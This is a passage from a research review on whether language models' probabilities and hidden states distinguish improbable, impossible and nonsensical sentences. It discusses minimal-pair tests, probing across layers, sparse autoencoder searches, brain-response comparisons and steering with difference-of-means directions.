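| The actor won the award / The actor won the battle | 395 | 86–93% | 99% |
| The cop is arresting the criminal / The criminal is arresting the cop | 38 | 79–89% | 100% |
| The nanny tutored the boy / The boy tutored the nanny | 129 | 74–84% | 95% |

Even very small models scored high where the faulty sentence was impossible, but the models did less well where it was merely unlikely. People found the pairs about arrests easy, so ambiguous test items do not explain the whole gap. Larger models did better on the unlikely events, but even the largest did not match people.

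Some errors were excusable because the human ratings also went against the intended answer, but others were not. Four of the five models gave "The trainee taught the craftsman" a higher probability than "The craftsman taught the trainee". Three also scored "The fedora adorned the milliner" above the sensible version, an error that Kauf and colleagues tentatively attribute to rare words.

The scores were much less useful when sentences were not compared in pairs. When Kauf and colleagues put all scores on the same 0-to-1 scale, people rated the possible sentences 0.78 higher on average than the impossible ones, but the models' scores differed by only 0.19, and the two groups overlapped heavily. Swapping the nouns changed a model's score little, with the scores of the two versions correlating at between 0.57 and 0.95. Replacing words with near-synonyms changed it a lot. For sentences that describe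 much the same event, such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The instructor purchased the computer", human ratings correlated at 0.90, but the models' scores correlated at 0.56 at most. A single threshold on the raw score therefore could not separate the sensible sentences from the senseless ones.

Kauf, Lenci and colleagues (2024) repeated the test in *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility*, using three 7-billion-parameter models and versions of them further trained to follow instructions. Accuracy was 93–97% on the impossible events and 71–82% on unlikely ones, such as the nanny and the boy. The further training, which all chat assistants receive, mostly left the scores unchanged, but it lowered Mistral's accuracy on the unlikely events from 82% to 73%. The log-probabilities were still a more reliable measure of plausibility than the models' answers to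 direct questions about it.

Newer models have narrowed the gap. In *Unpredictable But Expected* (2026), every model gave the plausible sentence in each pair a higher probability when there was no context. Results were uneven when a context made an implausible sentence appropriate, with an unusual protagonist raising its probability more often than an unrealistic scenario did.

### Impossible but on topic

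A model could pass most of these tests without registering impossibility, because the sensible sentence also describes a typical event and its words are usually related. Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025), in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, separated possibility, typicality and relatedness to the topic with sentences that differ in one word. A doctor (typical and related), a patient (unusual but related) or a guest (unusual and unrelated) can discover a cure for a disease. Medication (related) and a stamp (unrelated) can't, because neither is animate.

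They tested dozens of open models with up to 14 billion parameters, none of which had received training beyond predicting text. The accuracies on the English sentences were as follows:

| Possible ending | Impossible ending | Accuracy, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|---|
| doctor | stamp | 95.5–100% |
| doctor | medication | 85.8–98.1% |
| patient | stamp | 87.1–98.7% |
| patient | medication | 69.0–79.4% |
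| guest | stamp | 68.4–84.5% |
| guest | medication | 16.8–42.6% |

In the last row, every model did worse than guessing. The relation between medication and disease outweighed the fact that medication can't discover anything. Llama 3.1 8B got every doctor-and-stamp pair right but only 31% of the pairs in this row. The models also tended to assign a higher probability to a car getting a parking ticket from "the brake" than from "the explorer". On a smaller set of Mandarin sentences, no model scored above 50% on the equivalent comparison.

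Michaelov and colleagues also tested ten sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. Accuracy on pairs like the doctor and the stamp rose from 75.5% for the smallest model to 100% for the largest. Scale did not help on pairs like the guest and the medication, where accuracy was 29.7% for the smallest model and 29.0% for the largest. Accuracy on these pairs also never rose above chance during training.

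The experiment used 154 English sentence pairs and tested only one kind of impossibility, an inanimate thing in an animate role. Readers might also take some of the impossible sentences figuratively, though human raters found them significantly less plausible than the possible ones. These limitations don't easily explain why the same models did so well when the impossible word was off topic. A statistical analysis of all the English pairs found that relatedness, typicality and word frequency each had a separate effect on whether a model was right.

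Words earlier in a text can have a similar effect. *When Context Misleads* (2026) measures surprisal at a critical word in short Dutch texts, some of which are incoherent because an earlier part does not match that word. Surprisal was highest when neither the relevant part of the text nor a distractor matched the word. It was lower when only the distractor matched, even though the text was still incoherent.

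### Impossible and inconceivable

In *Shades of Zero*, Hu and colleagues asked whether probability also separates events that are impossible in this world from events that could not happen in any world. Each of their 70 items starts with an everyday activity and has several endings. For example, "washing your hair with" can end with "shampoo" (probable), "detergent" (improbable), "a rainbow" (impossible) or "applause" (inconceivable). The models also received an ungrammatical ending, such as "washing your hair with if", as a baseline.

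The participants' labels matched the intended category for 96% of the probable descriptions but only 55% of the improbable ones, many of which they called probable. They identified nonsense more consistently than they distinguished probable events from improbable ones. However, the separate group that rated likelihood gave both impossible and inconceivable events ratings near zero.

If the mind sorted events by likelihood alone, it could use cut-offs. Hu and colleagues give the example of one in a hundred for improbable events, one in a million for impossible ones and one in a trillion for inconceivable ones. They take the ratings as evidence against a simple version of this idea. But a scale from 0 to 100 can barely distinguish a millionth from a trillionth, so people could be sorting by differences in likelihood that their ratings could not show.

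In five models from the GPT-2 and Llama 3 families, with between 124 million and 70 billion parameters, average surprisal rose from probable to improbable to impossible to inconceivable events. A baseline that relied on counts of word sequences failed to separate the categories, so familiarity with particular phrases alone does not explain the models' success. Probability also predicted people's likelihood ratings across the categories, but it varied widely among impossible and inconceivable events, which people rated near zero.

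Hu and colleagues then followed an open model, OLMo, through its training. It distinguished inconceivable descriptions from impossible ones before it distinguished impossible from improbable ones. This order makes sense if inconceivable descriptions are the easiest to recognise from the kinds of words they contain, since they use an abstract noun where the sentence calls for a concrete one. Young children also tend to judge improbable events impossible and learn the difference later.

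These results show that probability can distinguish impossible events from inconceivable ones on average, but not that it would do so for a given sentence. The test also had no inconceivable endings that were deliberately close to the topic. "Chilling a drink using coolness" makes no more sense than "chilling a drink using yesterday", but the results with the medication suggest that a model would give it a higher probability. If so, some inconceivable events could get higher probabilities than impossible or even improbable ones.

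### Why a low probability is ambiguous

Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, directly compared several causes of low probability. They tested eight open models with up to 32 billion parameters on 50 sets of sentences. In one set, John craves a glass of "cold water", "cold beer", "cold tears", "cold laptops" or "water cold". Tears are odd but drinkable, laptops break a selectional restriction, and "water cold" breaks the rules of word order. If surprisal measured grammaticality, the surprisal of "water cold" should have stood out from the rest.

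All three kinds of odd sentence had significantly higher surprisal than the ordinary "cold beer" sentence, so every model was sensitive to something being wrong. But sentences like the one about laptops were more surprising than the ungrammatical ones in all eight models. The odd but possible sentences were about as surprising as the ungrammatical ones in seven models and more surprising in the eighth. Surprisal values for the three kinds overlapped heavily.

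Leivada and colleagues conclude that probability is not a reliable proxy for grammaticality. They compare it to a diner's look of disgust, which may come from too much salt or too much oregano. A test that varies only the salt will make disgust look like a specific response to salt. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues agree that several factors affect probability, but defend the minimal pair as a way to isolate one of them. The two positions are compatible for most practical purposes. A researcher who builds a pair knows which sentence is faulty and why, but a user's question comes with no matching sentence or label, so a low probability could result from nonsense, a rare name, a scrambled phrase or an original metaphor.

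A sentence's total probability also discards most of what the model computed about the sentence. Directions in the hidden states can separate some of these categories better than probability does, which suggests that models represent distinctions that are less clear in the probabilities they assign to sentences.

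## The layers at which an anomaly becomes detectable

Surprisal and sentence probability are computed from a model's last layer, but every layer produces hidden states, so researchers can also test how deep in the network an anomaly becomes detectable. Depth matters because a token's embedding depends only on that token. If a probe on the embeddings separated "baking a cake inside a sigh" from "baking a cake inside an oven", it would only be detecting the word "sigh". A signal that appears after several layers have combined the words is more likely to reflect how they fit together, although individual words can still produce it.

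### Atypical hidden states in BERT and its relatives

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *How is BERT surprised?*, looked for anomalies without training a probe on any. They used BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, three models with 12 layers and hidden states of 768 numbers. BERT and RoBERTa learn by filling in missing words, not by continuing a text, so each token can attend to the words after it as well as those before it. Li and colleagues ran 1,000 ordinary sentences from the British National Corpus through each model and, at every layer, fitted a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve in 768 dimensions) to the hidden states of all the tokens. A new token with hidden state $h$ at layer $\ell$ then gets the score

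$$G = -\log p(h \mid \mu_\ell, \Sigma_\ell) = \tfrac{1}{2}d^2 + \tfrac{D}{2}\log(2\pi) + \tfrac{1}{2}\log|\Sigma_\ell|, \qquad d^2 = (h-\mu_\ell)^{\top}\Sigma_\ell^{-1}(h-\mu_\ell).$$

Here $\mu_\ell$ is the average hidden state at that layer, $\Sigma_\ell$ is the covariance matrix, which records how the hidden state's entries vary individually and together, and $D$ is 768. Within a layer, only the Mahalanobis distance $d$ differs from token to token. It measures how far $h$ lies from the average relative to the usual spread in that direction. If ordinary hidden states had a standard deviation of 10 along one axis and 1 along another, a state 5 units from the average along the first axis would have a $d$ of 0.5, and a state 5 units away along the second would have a $d$ of 5.

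Li and colleagues call $G$ surprisal, but it measures how unusual a word's hidden state is compared with those from ordinary text, whatever the cause, rather than the surprisal of the word itself. In the lower layers of all three models, hidden states were unusual mostly because the words were infrequent, an effect that faded towards the upper layers.

In a test of the method, a minimal pair counted as correct if the faulty sentence's token scores had the higher total. On BLiMP, a collection of 67,000 pairs that mainly tests grammar, RoBERTa reached 83.0% at its best layer. GPT-2's sentence probabilities had reached 80.1%.

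The main experiment used twelve sets of pairs, most of them from earlier studies of human readers. Some had a grammatical error ("The cats won't eating the food that Mary gives them"). Others broke a selectional restriction ("The cats won't bake the food that Mary gives them"). A third kind broke no rule but described something unlikely, such as a customer serving a waitress, which Li and colleagues call a commonsense anomaly. For each set and layer they computed

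$$\text{gap}_\ell = \frac{\text{mean}(G_{\text{faulty}} - G_{\text{sound}})}{\text{standard deviation}(G_{\text{faulty}} - G_{\text{sound}})},$$

where each $G$ is a sentence's total. In RoBERTa, grammatical errors produced a clear gap as early as layers 3 to 4, and broken selectional restrictions generally did so only from about layer 9. Commonsense anomalies produced a gap close to zero at every layer.

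Only RoBERTa showed a gap for grammatical errors at earlier layers than for errors of meaning; BERT and XLNet showed a gap for grammatical errors only. Even in RoBERTa, one of the five sets with broken selectional restrictions ("The pilot amazed the airplane") produced an early gap, as the grammatical errors did. Li and colleagues compare this to early research on the N400 and P600, which linked the N400 to meaning and the P600 to grammar until exceptions accumulated. They suggest that the real dividing line may be something other than grammar and meaning.

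The lack of a signal for commonsense anomalies is partly due to the method. When Li and colleagues hid the critical word and asked RoBERTa to fill it in, it gave the sensible word a higher probability in 94% of pairs such as "Prosecutors accuse defendants" and "Prosecutors accuse sheriffs". The Gaussian score got 49% of the same pairs right, which is about chance. RoBERTa therefore distinguished the two kinds of sentence, but the anomalous ones did not push its hidden states outside the normal range. The score can only detect an anomaly that moves hidden states in a direction in which ordinary text varies little.

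### One averaged number in Phi-2

*In Machina N400* (Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou) tests Phi-2, a model with 2.7 billion parameters and 32 layers that processes text strictly from left to right. Each of the 1,520 test sentences consists of a profession, a place, a verb and an object, and half end in an object that makes no sense. "The baker near the school bakes", for example, ends in either "bread" or "sunlight".

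Their classifier was much simpler than the usual linear probe. Its only input for each sentence and layer was the average of all the values in the tokens' hidden states, so it could do little more than choose a cut-off. It beat chance reliably only in layers 18 to 30, and its AUROC peaked at 0.723 in layer 22.

Averaging is equivalent to a linear probe with equal weights, and there is no particular reason for a semantic clash to lie along that one direction. Averaging over tokens also dilutes the signal, because the hidden states before the last noun are identical in both versions of a sentence. The failure in the first 17 layers therefore shows only that the average doesn't reveal the fault there; the hidden states may still contain it. Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou tried adding the median, variance and two other summary statistics, without a reliable improvement, but these also ignore which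 hidden dimension each value comes from.

The nouns create a problem in the opposite direction. A fixed list paired each profession with a verb, one expected object and one senseless object. If "sunlight" and "gravity" occur only as senseless endings, a classifier can succeed by detecting something these nouns share, such as being things nobody can make, even if the model never related them to the verb. Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou split the sentences into training and test portions, but they acknowledge that some words may appear in both. The anomaly was also always in the last word. A stronger design would use each noun in both roles, so that a baker bakes sunlight in one sentence and a plant absorbs it in another.

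The second analysis in *In Machina N400* asks how many directions the hidden states spread across. For a set of sentences, the covariance matrix of the hidden states has eigenvalues $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_n$, each of which gives the variance along one independent direction. The participation ratio combines them:

$$PR = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}.$$

If the variance is equal in four directions and zero elsewhere, the ratio is 4. If all of it lies in one direction, the ratio is 1. If it lies in two directions, with variances of 3 and 1, the ratio is 16/10, or 1.6.

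In layers 1 to 6, the senseless sentences spread over slightly more directions than the sound ones, with the largest difference, 1.9, at layer 5. The participation ratio, which measures this spread, was the same for both groups at about layer 12, and after that it was slightly lower for the senseless sentences. Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou interpret this as exploration, in which the network tries to integrate conflicting cues, followed by consolidation. However, the participation ratio describes a whole set of sentences and cannot classify any one of them. The early difference also appears well before the classifier could detect the anomaly, at a depth where word identity still dominates the hidden states. The same difference would probably appear if the senseless nouns were more varied than the sensible ones.

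### Contradictions and paradoxes in Gemma 3

Lee avoided the problem of repeated wording by keeping each family of statements together, and used faults that are harder to trace to one word. The prompt asked Gemma 3 4B to label each statement as coherent, a contradiction, a paradox or underdetermined, and then to explain the label in a sentence. An underdetermined statement raises a real conceptual puzzle without contradicting itself. Lee's example is the claim that a ship is still the same ship after all its planks are replaced. The probe read the hidden state of the prompt's last token, just before the model began to answer.

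Gemma gave the expected label for 47 of the 85 statements (55.3%). Most of its errors came from overusing the paradox label, which it gave to 58 statements, including 31 of the 32 paradoxes, half of the 24 contradictions and 8 of the 17 coherent statements. When the labels are grouped into coherent and not coherent, Gemma rejected 92.6% of the problematic statements but accepted only 41.2% of the coherent ones, for a balanced accuracy of 0.67.

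The probe was at chance at the embedding layer, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.69 at layer 12, peaked at 0.79 at layer 18 and stayed above 0.70 through the final layer. Its peak was higher than the accuracy of Gemma's own verdicts, so the hidden states held somewhat more information about coherence than the answers conveyed. The comparison favours the probe, though, because it learned from labelled examples which inputs to count as coherent, while Gemma had only a one-sentence instruction. Some of the labels are also debatable. "This sentence is false" counts as a paradox and "The previous sentence is false" as its coherent counterpart, although the second makes little sense without a previous sentence.

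A second probe predicted whether Gemma would call a statement coherent, regardless of whether it was. This probe peaked at 0.92 at layer 17, though the exact figure is unstable because Gemma called only 12 statements coherent. Since this peak is so close to layer 18, the signal there in the first result may reflect Gemma preparing the judgement that the prompt asked for. That signal might not arise when a model reads a contradictory statement while doing some other task, which is when models go along with nonsense.

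These results are from the first version of Lee's paper. The paper has also appeared under the title *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language*. The first version could not test that stronger claim because none of its four labels covered ordinary falsehoods, such as a wrong capital city.

### Searching for a dedicated detector

A probe finds whatever combination of numbers best predicts a label, while a sparse autoencoder could isolate a single feature that becomes active when the input is faulty. Lee's candidates for such features came from layer 12, six layers before the probe's peak. One was active only on paradoxes, but on just 9% of them, or three statements. Lee worded each paradox in four ways, so all three could be versions of the same one. Another candidate was active on 25% of the paradoxes, but also on 6–8% of the statements in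 each of the other classes. Several of the rest mostly followed the overall size of the hidden state, with correlations of up to 0.91, so they may reflect scale rather than content.

Hardy and Padó (2026) ran a much stricter search in *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?*, using the minimal pairs in BLiMP and six models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters, each with a ready-made sparse autoencoder. At four depths in each model, they picked the features that were more active on faulty sentences than on their sound partners, set those features to zero, and measured the change in each sentence's log-probability. If the features detect faults, they should lower the probability of faulty sentences, so removing them should make those sentences more probable, leave sound sentences alone, and affect faulty sentences more than sound ones. Hardy and Padó compared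 each result with the effect of removing an equal number of random features.

In GPT-2, removing 15 features at layer 10 raised the log-probability of sentences with broken selectional restrictions by 0.43 on average, while removing random features had almost no effect. But removing the 15 features also raised the log-probability of sound sentences by 0.22, so the search had not found detectors of the fault, only features with more influence on faulty sentences. Only one of the 13 grammatical phenomena met all three conditions with statistical significance, and only in GPT-2. No feature was shared across all the phenomena.

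The first condition held widely, so the models contain information that bears on these faults and affects their predictions. Hardy and Padó conclude that this information is not cleanly separable from general information about a sentence. They allow that their selection method may have missed the right features, that the autoencoders may have merged those features into others, or that the information may be spread over several layers. Their result is evidence against a dedicated nonsense detector of the kind Lee's candidates might suggest, but not against the possibility that a fault can be read from many numbers at once.

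### What the three studies have in common

The table puts the studies on a common scale. The last column divides the layer number by the number of layers in the model.

| Model | Fault | Measure | Layers | Share of depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa (12 layers) | grammatical error | atypical hidden states | 3–4 | 25–33% |
| RoBERTa (12 layers) | broken selectional restriction | atypical hidden states | 9 and above | 75% and above |
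| Phi-2 (32 layers) | senseless last noun | one averaged number | 18–30, peak at 22 | 56–94%, peak at 69% |
| Gemma 3 4B (34 layers) | contradiction, paradox or puzzle | linear probe | peak at 18 | 53% |

Semantic anomalies were hard to detect in the first few layers and became detectable from the middle of the network onwards. This pattern has held across three models of different designs and three different measures. It would be expected from the architecture, since a clash between words cannot show until attention has combined information from those words. The studies do not support a more precise claim, such as that models check whether a sentence makes sense at a particular layer or fraction of depth.

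The layer where an anomaly becomes detectable is hard to pinpoint, partly because it depends on which token's hidden state researchers read. In Gemma, information about a statement has to travel through attention to the last token of the prompt before a probe can find it there, so the model may have marked the clash at the offending word many layers before layer 18. A probe on Gemma's embedding can only score at chance if every prompt ends in the same token, so that result is not informative either. The layer where a signal first appears can also be far from the layer where it is strongest. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, probes for grammar generally worked best in the middle layers of six models with between 1 and 9 billion parameters. This is consistent with the early signal in RoBERTa, but comparing the early onset in one model with the middle peak in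 another would give the wrong order for grammar and meaning.

The same paper reports that the signal for grammar extended beyond the best layers. Probes given only a tiny random selection of the numbers from all layers still did better than chance. Probes restricted to about ten well-chosen numbers also worked well on BLiMP. A peak in a layer-by-layer curve therefore marks where a property is easiest to read, and other layers may hold much the same information.

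Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, tested 25 models of up to 14 billion parameters, with two controls that would improve the studies of nonsense. They subtracted from each hidden state the average for the same token, so that a probe could not succeed merely by recognising a word. They also ran the probe on the token just before each error, where it should fail because the two sentences of a pair do not yet differ in grammaticality. The probes, computed as difference-of-means directions, separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, and plausibility and other properties of the sentences could not fully explain the separation. This suggests that models represent grammatical errors at least partly separately from implausible meanings. However, Li and Kim examined only the last layer, so their results don't show at what depth the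 separation arises.

None of these experiments on faulty sentences used a model with more than 14 billion parameters, and the three that traced semantic faults layer by layer used models with at most 4 billion. A larger model might detect a fault proportionally earlier in its layers because it has more of them, or might detect kinds of fault that these models miss. The RoBERTa result for commonsense anomalies is the most likely to be outdated.

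### Why layers are not milliseconds

*In Machina N400* compares Phi-2's late signal with the human N400. Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou suggest that brains and models may both evaluate meaning only after integrating enough context, but they warn that similar timing would not show a similar mechanism. The comparison has some independent support. In *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain*, Goldstein, Ham and colleagues (2025) recorded from electrodes on the surface of the brain while nine epilepsy patients listened to a 30-minute podcast. They fed the same words to GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, and found the delay after a word's onset at which each layer's hidden states best predicted the brain's activity.

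Deeper layers matched later brain activity. In the inferior frontal gyrus, a region that includes Broca's area, the correlation between a layer's number and the delay at which it best matched brain activity was 0.85. In the temporal pole, the correlation was 0.93, and the best delay ranged from about 100 milliseconds before the word began for the first layer to about 400 milliseconds after for the last. Llama 2 gave similar results. Goldstein and colleagues showed that a simple blend of the first and last layers could not reproduce the pattern.

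A correlation of this kind describes order, though, and can't be used to convert layers to milliseconds. The range of delays was smaller in other regions than in the temporal pole, so the same layer corresponded to different times in different places. In the middle superior temporal gyrus, close to the part of the brain that first processes sound, there was no clear order. The main figures also come from words that GPT-2 XL had ranked as the most likely continuation, which are the least anomalous, although Goldstein and colleagues found similar results for words the model had failed to predict.

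*Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally* (Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues, 2025) compares surprisal at different layers of 21 open models, with up to 66 billion parameters, against 15 sets of measurements from human readers. It calculates surprisal at intermediate layers with the logit lens, which converts an earlier layer's hidden state into word probabilities as if it were the last layer's. Surprisal from earlier layers better predicted how long readers first looked at a word, which takes about 200 milliseconds, while surprisal from later layers better predicted the N400 brain response. The difference was statistically significant across all the data.

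Individual sets of N400 recordings did not consistently follow this pattern. The best predictions came from the last fifth of the layers in one set, the middle fifth in another and the first fifth in a third. In a fourth set, the best layers moved from the first fifth to the last when Kuribayashi and colleagues switched to a variant of the method that adds a trained correction for each layer. In an exploratory analysis of the P600, they could not confirm that slower responses correspond to later layers. This does not support Krieger and colleagues' suggestion that earlier layers might match the N400 and later ones the P600. According to *Reader Proficiency Shapes Layer-wise Surprisal Profiles* (2026), the match between layers and reading also depends on the reader's proficiency.

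*Investigating the Timescales of Language Processing with EEG and Language Models* (2024) associates a single deep layer of a model with two EEG responses at different times, a negative one around 200 milliseconds and a positive one after 600 milliseconds that resembles a P600.

The mismatch has structural causes. A transformer processes all the tokens of a prompt together, one layer at a time, while a listener hears words one after another and may still be processing one when the next arrives. Goldstein and colleagues suggest that recurrent networks, which apply the same computation repeatedly over time, might be a better model of processing within one area of the brain. They also cite evidence that a layer's function can change with the input. *Deep LLM layers expose passage-level context in EEG during silent reading* (2026) cites earlier work showing that, in models that read from left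 to right, deeper layers hold less information about the current word and more about the next one. A weaker signal near the top of the network, such as the one in Phi-2 after layer 30, may therefore reflect only this shift toward predicting the next word.

The N400 is an unreliable sign of nonsense, so even an exact match in timing would be weak evidence that a model registers nonsense. Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou propose recording brain activity from people who read the same sentences as the model. This experiment would be most informative with sentences where the N400 does not reflect whether the sentence makes sense, such as one in which John opens the menu after he has left the restaurant. If a probe trained on obvious clashes also separated those sentences from sensible ones, it would be tracking something closer to the P600 than to the N400, regardless of the layer.

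## How models separate the improbable, the impossible and the nonsensical

A probe that separates faulty sentences from sound ones may be responding to anything unusual. A signal specific to nonsense would also have to separate inconceivable events, such as "chilling a drink using yesterday", from impossible ones ("using fire") and merely unusual ones ("using snow"). Lepori and colleagues tested whether hidden states distinguish these categories.

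### Building a direction between two categories

Lepori and colleagues started from Hu and colleagues' event descriptions, which fall into four categories, and computed a difference-of-means direction for each of the six pairs of categories. For the probable–impossible pair, they ran the model separately on sentences such as "Someone chilled a drink using ice." and "Someone chilled a drink using fire." They then subtracted the hidden state at the full stop of the impossible sentence from the one at the full stop of the probable sentence, and averaged these differences over all the minimal pairs.

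Each layer yields a different direction, so they chose the layer by five-fold cross-validation. They split the pairs into five parts, computed a direction from four, and counted how many pairs in the fifth that direction ordered correctly. After testing on each part in turn, they kept the layer with the best accuracy (the median one if several tied) and recomputed its direction from all the pairs.

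A toy model whose hidden states hold only two numbers shows the arithmetic. All the values are invented.

| Sentence | Hidden state at the full stop |
|---|---|
| Someone chilled a drink using ice. | (4, 1) |
| Someone chilled a drink using fire. | (1, 2) |
| Someone built a bridge out of steel. | (7, 6) |
| Someone built a bridge out of soup. | (2, 3) |

The differences are (3, −1) for the drinks and (5, 3) for the bridges, so the direction is their average, $v = (4, 1)$. Now take a new pair. If baking a cake inside an oven has the hidden state (3, 6) and baking it inside a freezer has (1, 7), the dot products with $v$ are

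$$4\cdot 3 + 1\cdot 6 = 18 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 4\cdot 1 + 1\cdot 7 = 11,$$

and the method correctly picks the oven as the probable one. Suppose that cleaning a car has the state (0, 5) and cleaning a cloud (−1, 4). They score 5 and 0, which is again the right order. But the car scores lower than the freezer, so no single cut-off could accept the car and reject the freezer. Accuracy on pairs can therefore be perfect even when the scores are useless for judging one sentence alone, which was also the weakness of sentence probability.

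### Tests on sentences from other studies

Lepori and colleagues used eleven open models: four sizes of GPT-2, Llama 3.2 with 1 and 3 billion parameters, OLMo 2 with 1, 7 and 13 billion, and Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion. In the sentences used to find the directions, impossible events break physical laws, and inconceivable ones are described with an abstract noun in place of a concrete one. The test sentences came from three other studies and contain different faults, so a direction that detected only the original faults would fail on them.

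Brandon Goulding and colleagues supplied events that are impossible for other reasons, such as biology ("Someone is about to be born with 2 wings."). The other two sets contain inconceivable sentences in which an inanimate thing takes an animate role. Kauf and colleagues' pairs, such as the one about the teacher and the laptop, use the same words in a different order. Mariana Vega-Mendoza and colleagues wrote the third set for a study of event-related potentials. Its nonsensical endings can be closer to the topic than the sensible ones, as in "The scientific research was funded by the microscope" versus "funded by the traveler". Michaelov and colleagues had found that every model's probabilities did worse than guessing on sentences of this type.

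The directions were compared with three baselines. The first was sentence probability. The second was a principal component, one of the axes along which the hidden states of ordinary Wikipedia text vary most. The one used was whichever of the first three, at any layer, best sorted the original pairs. The third baseline was chosen in the same way from random directions, which shows how much of the accuracy comes from trying many candidates and keeping the best.

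In the five models with at least 2 billion parameters, the directions matched or beat sentence probability on every pairing in the test sets, sometimes by a wide margin, and they also beat the other two methods. The methods differed most on the difficult pairs, where only the directions were reliable both when the same words appeared in a different order and when the nonsense was on topic. Probability did about as well as the directions on the reordered sentences but tended to favour the wrong sentence when the nonsense was on topic. The principal components did well on the on-topic nonsense.

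Success on both sets also shows that the direction does not just register whether the last noun is animate. In the reordered pairs, the nonsensical sentence ends in a person ("bought the teacher") and the sensible one in a thing. In the research pairs this is reversed, so a direction that tracked only animacy would get one set right and the other wrong.

Results for the six smaller models were mixed. Probability was the better method for separating probable from inconceivable sentences, and Lepori and colleagues infer that these models have no single direction covering both sentences that put an abstract noun in a concrete role and sentences that make a laptop the buyer. Four of the six are versions of GPT-2, released in 2019, so the dividing line at 2 billion parameters may reflect older training as much as size.

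No test set contains both impossible and inconceivable sentences, so the direction between these two, which matters most for telling nonsense from fantasy, was tested only by cross-validation on the sentences used to build it. The inconceivable sentences in that set all have "a sigh", "applause" or "yesterday" in place of a concrete thing. A direction that only separated abstract from concrete last nouns would therefore also pass this test.

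### The inconceivable comes first

Lepori and colleagues also used the original sentences to trace when each distinction appears. The order was the same across model sizes, across the training of OLMo 2 7B, and across the layers of the five larger models. Directions first separated inconceivable sentences from the rest, then probable from impossible, then probable from improbable, and finally improbable from impossible.

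Hu and colleagues had found the same order in a model's surprisal during training, but little change with model size. Hidden states do change with size, so larger models seem to gain internal distinctions that have little effect on their average probabilities. Lepori and colleagues suggest that models learn to distinguish the inconceivable first because broken selectional restrictions leave traces in word statistics.

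The early separation of the inconceivable could therefore come partly from recognising nouns. This explanation fits the small models, which separate "a sigh" from "an oven" but whose directions transfer poorly to examples such as laptops buying teachers. It fits the larger models less well, because their directions did transfer.

### Agreement with human judgments

The analyses so far relied on researchers' labels for which sentences were impossible. People disagree about many cases, and Lepori and colleagues asked whether the directions reflect that disagreement. They took each sentence's dot products with the probable–improbable, improbable–impossible and impossible–inconceivable directions, and trained a logistic regression on these three numbers to predict what share of participants had chosen each category. They predicted the shares for each sentence with a regression trained on all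 the others. Lepori and colleagues also repeated the procedure with sentence probability in place of the three numbers, and with principal components and random directions.

These are some of the predictions for Gemma 2 9B on the sentences from Goulding and colleagues. Each figure is the estimated or actual share of people who would call the event possible.

| Someone is about to ... | People | From directions | From sentence probability |
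|---|---|---|---|
| clean a car | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| clean a road | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.62 |
| clean a cloud | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.57 |
| stay awake for 5 hours | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.59 |
| stay awake for 5 days | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| stay awake for 5 years | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.60 |

The probability-based estimates stay near 0.6 for every event. The direction-based estimates fall as the time without sleep grows from hours to years, and they are closest to 0.5 for the case that people disagreed about. However, the direction-based estimate of 0.25 for five years without sleep is still too high.

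The pattern in these six examples also holds on average. Across three sets of human judgments, estimates from the directions correlated better with people's answers than estimates from probability, had smaller errors, and better predicted which sentences people would disagree about. The directions have the advantage of giving three numbers per sentence where probability gives one, but principal components and random directions also give three and did worse. For the judgments that used all four categories, removing any one direction made the predictions significantly worse.

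The regressions also partly address the problem in the toy example, because they classify "clean a cloud" without being given "clean a car". They still need human answers to similar sentences, all of the form "Someone is about to ...", to set the cut-offs.

Lepori and colleagues then tried to interpret each direction by correlating the dot products with human ratings of sentences. One collection held 2,000 varied sentences rated from 1 to 7 on properties such as how easy they were to picture, how much sense they made and how grammatical they were. The probable–improbable direction correlated strongly with how likely people thought an event was, and less with anything else, including probabilities computed by other language models. The improbable–impossible direction correlated with several properties, so its meaning is less clear. The impossible–inconceivable direction correlated mainly with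 how easy a sentence was to imagine and how much it brought physical objects or places to mind.

The paper hypothesizes that people may tell the impossible from the inconceivable by trying to picture it. We can easily picture a cake in a freezer, but not a cake inside a sigh. Philosophers have discussed this idea since Hume, but the correlation is weak support for it. Sentences about physical objects are easier to picture than sentences about abstractions, so a direction that only separated concrete nouns from abstract ones would produce the same pattern of correlations.

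### Does the model use these directions?

Lepori and colleagues tested whether the directions affect what a model writes by steering two of the smaller models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, while they continued 30 new openings such as "Someone fed the child with a". At the chosen layer, they added one of three directions, multiplied by 5, to the hidden state of every token. The directions lead from the probable towards the improbable, the impossible and the inconceivable, respectively.

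Without steering, Gemma's completions had the child being fed with a spoon, a bottle of milk or a syringe. Steering towards the impossible produced a song, a video game or a snake, and steering towards the inconceivable produced a smile, a team or "good thing". Steering worked badly in other examples. Llama's completions still had the ball being hit with a hammer, a bat or a club when the model was steered towards the inconceivable, and Gemma sometimes produced fragments of web-page code.

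Lepori and colleagues measured how surprising the first five tokens of each continuation were under the unsteered model. Average surprisal was lowest without steering and rose with steering toward improbable, then impossible, then inconceivable. Hu and colleagues found the same order for human-written sentences, and Lepori and colleagues take the match as preliminary evidence that steering had the intended effect.

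This measure is weak evidence, because almost any large change to the hidden states makes the output more surprising, and Lepori and colleagues compared their directions only with no steering, not with random directions of the same length. The order of the three conditions could also come from the lengths of the directions. If inconceivable sentences lie further from probable ones in the hidden states than improbable sentences do, the direction between them is longer, and multiplying each direction by 5 produces the largest change for the inconceivable. A better test would have people sort the continuations into the four categories, to show whether steering toward the impossible produces impossible events or merely odd text.

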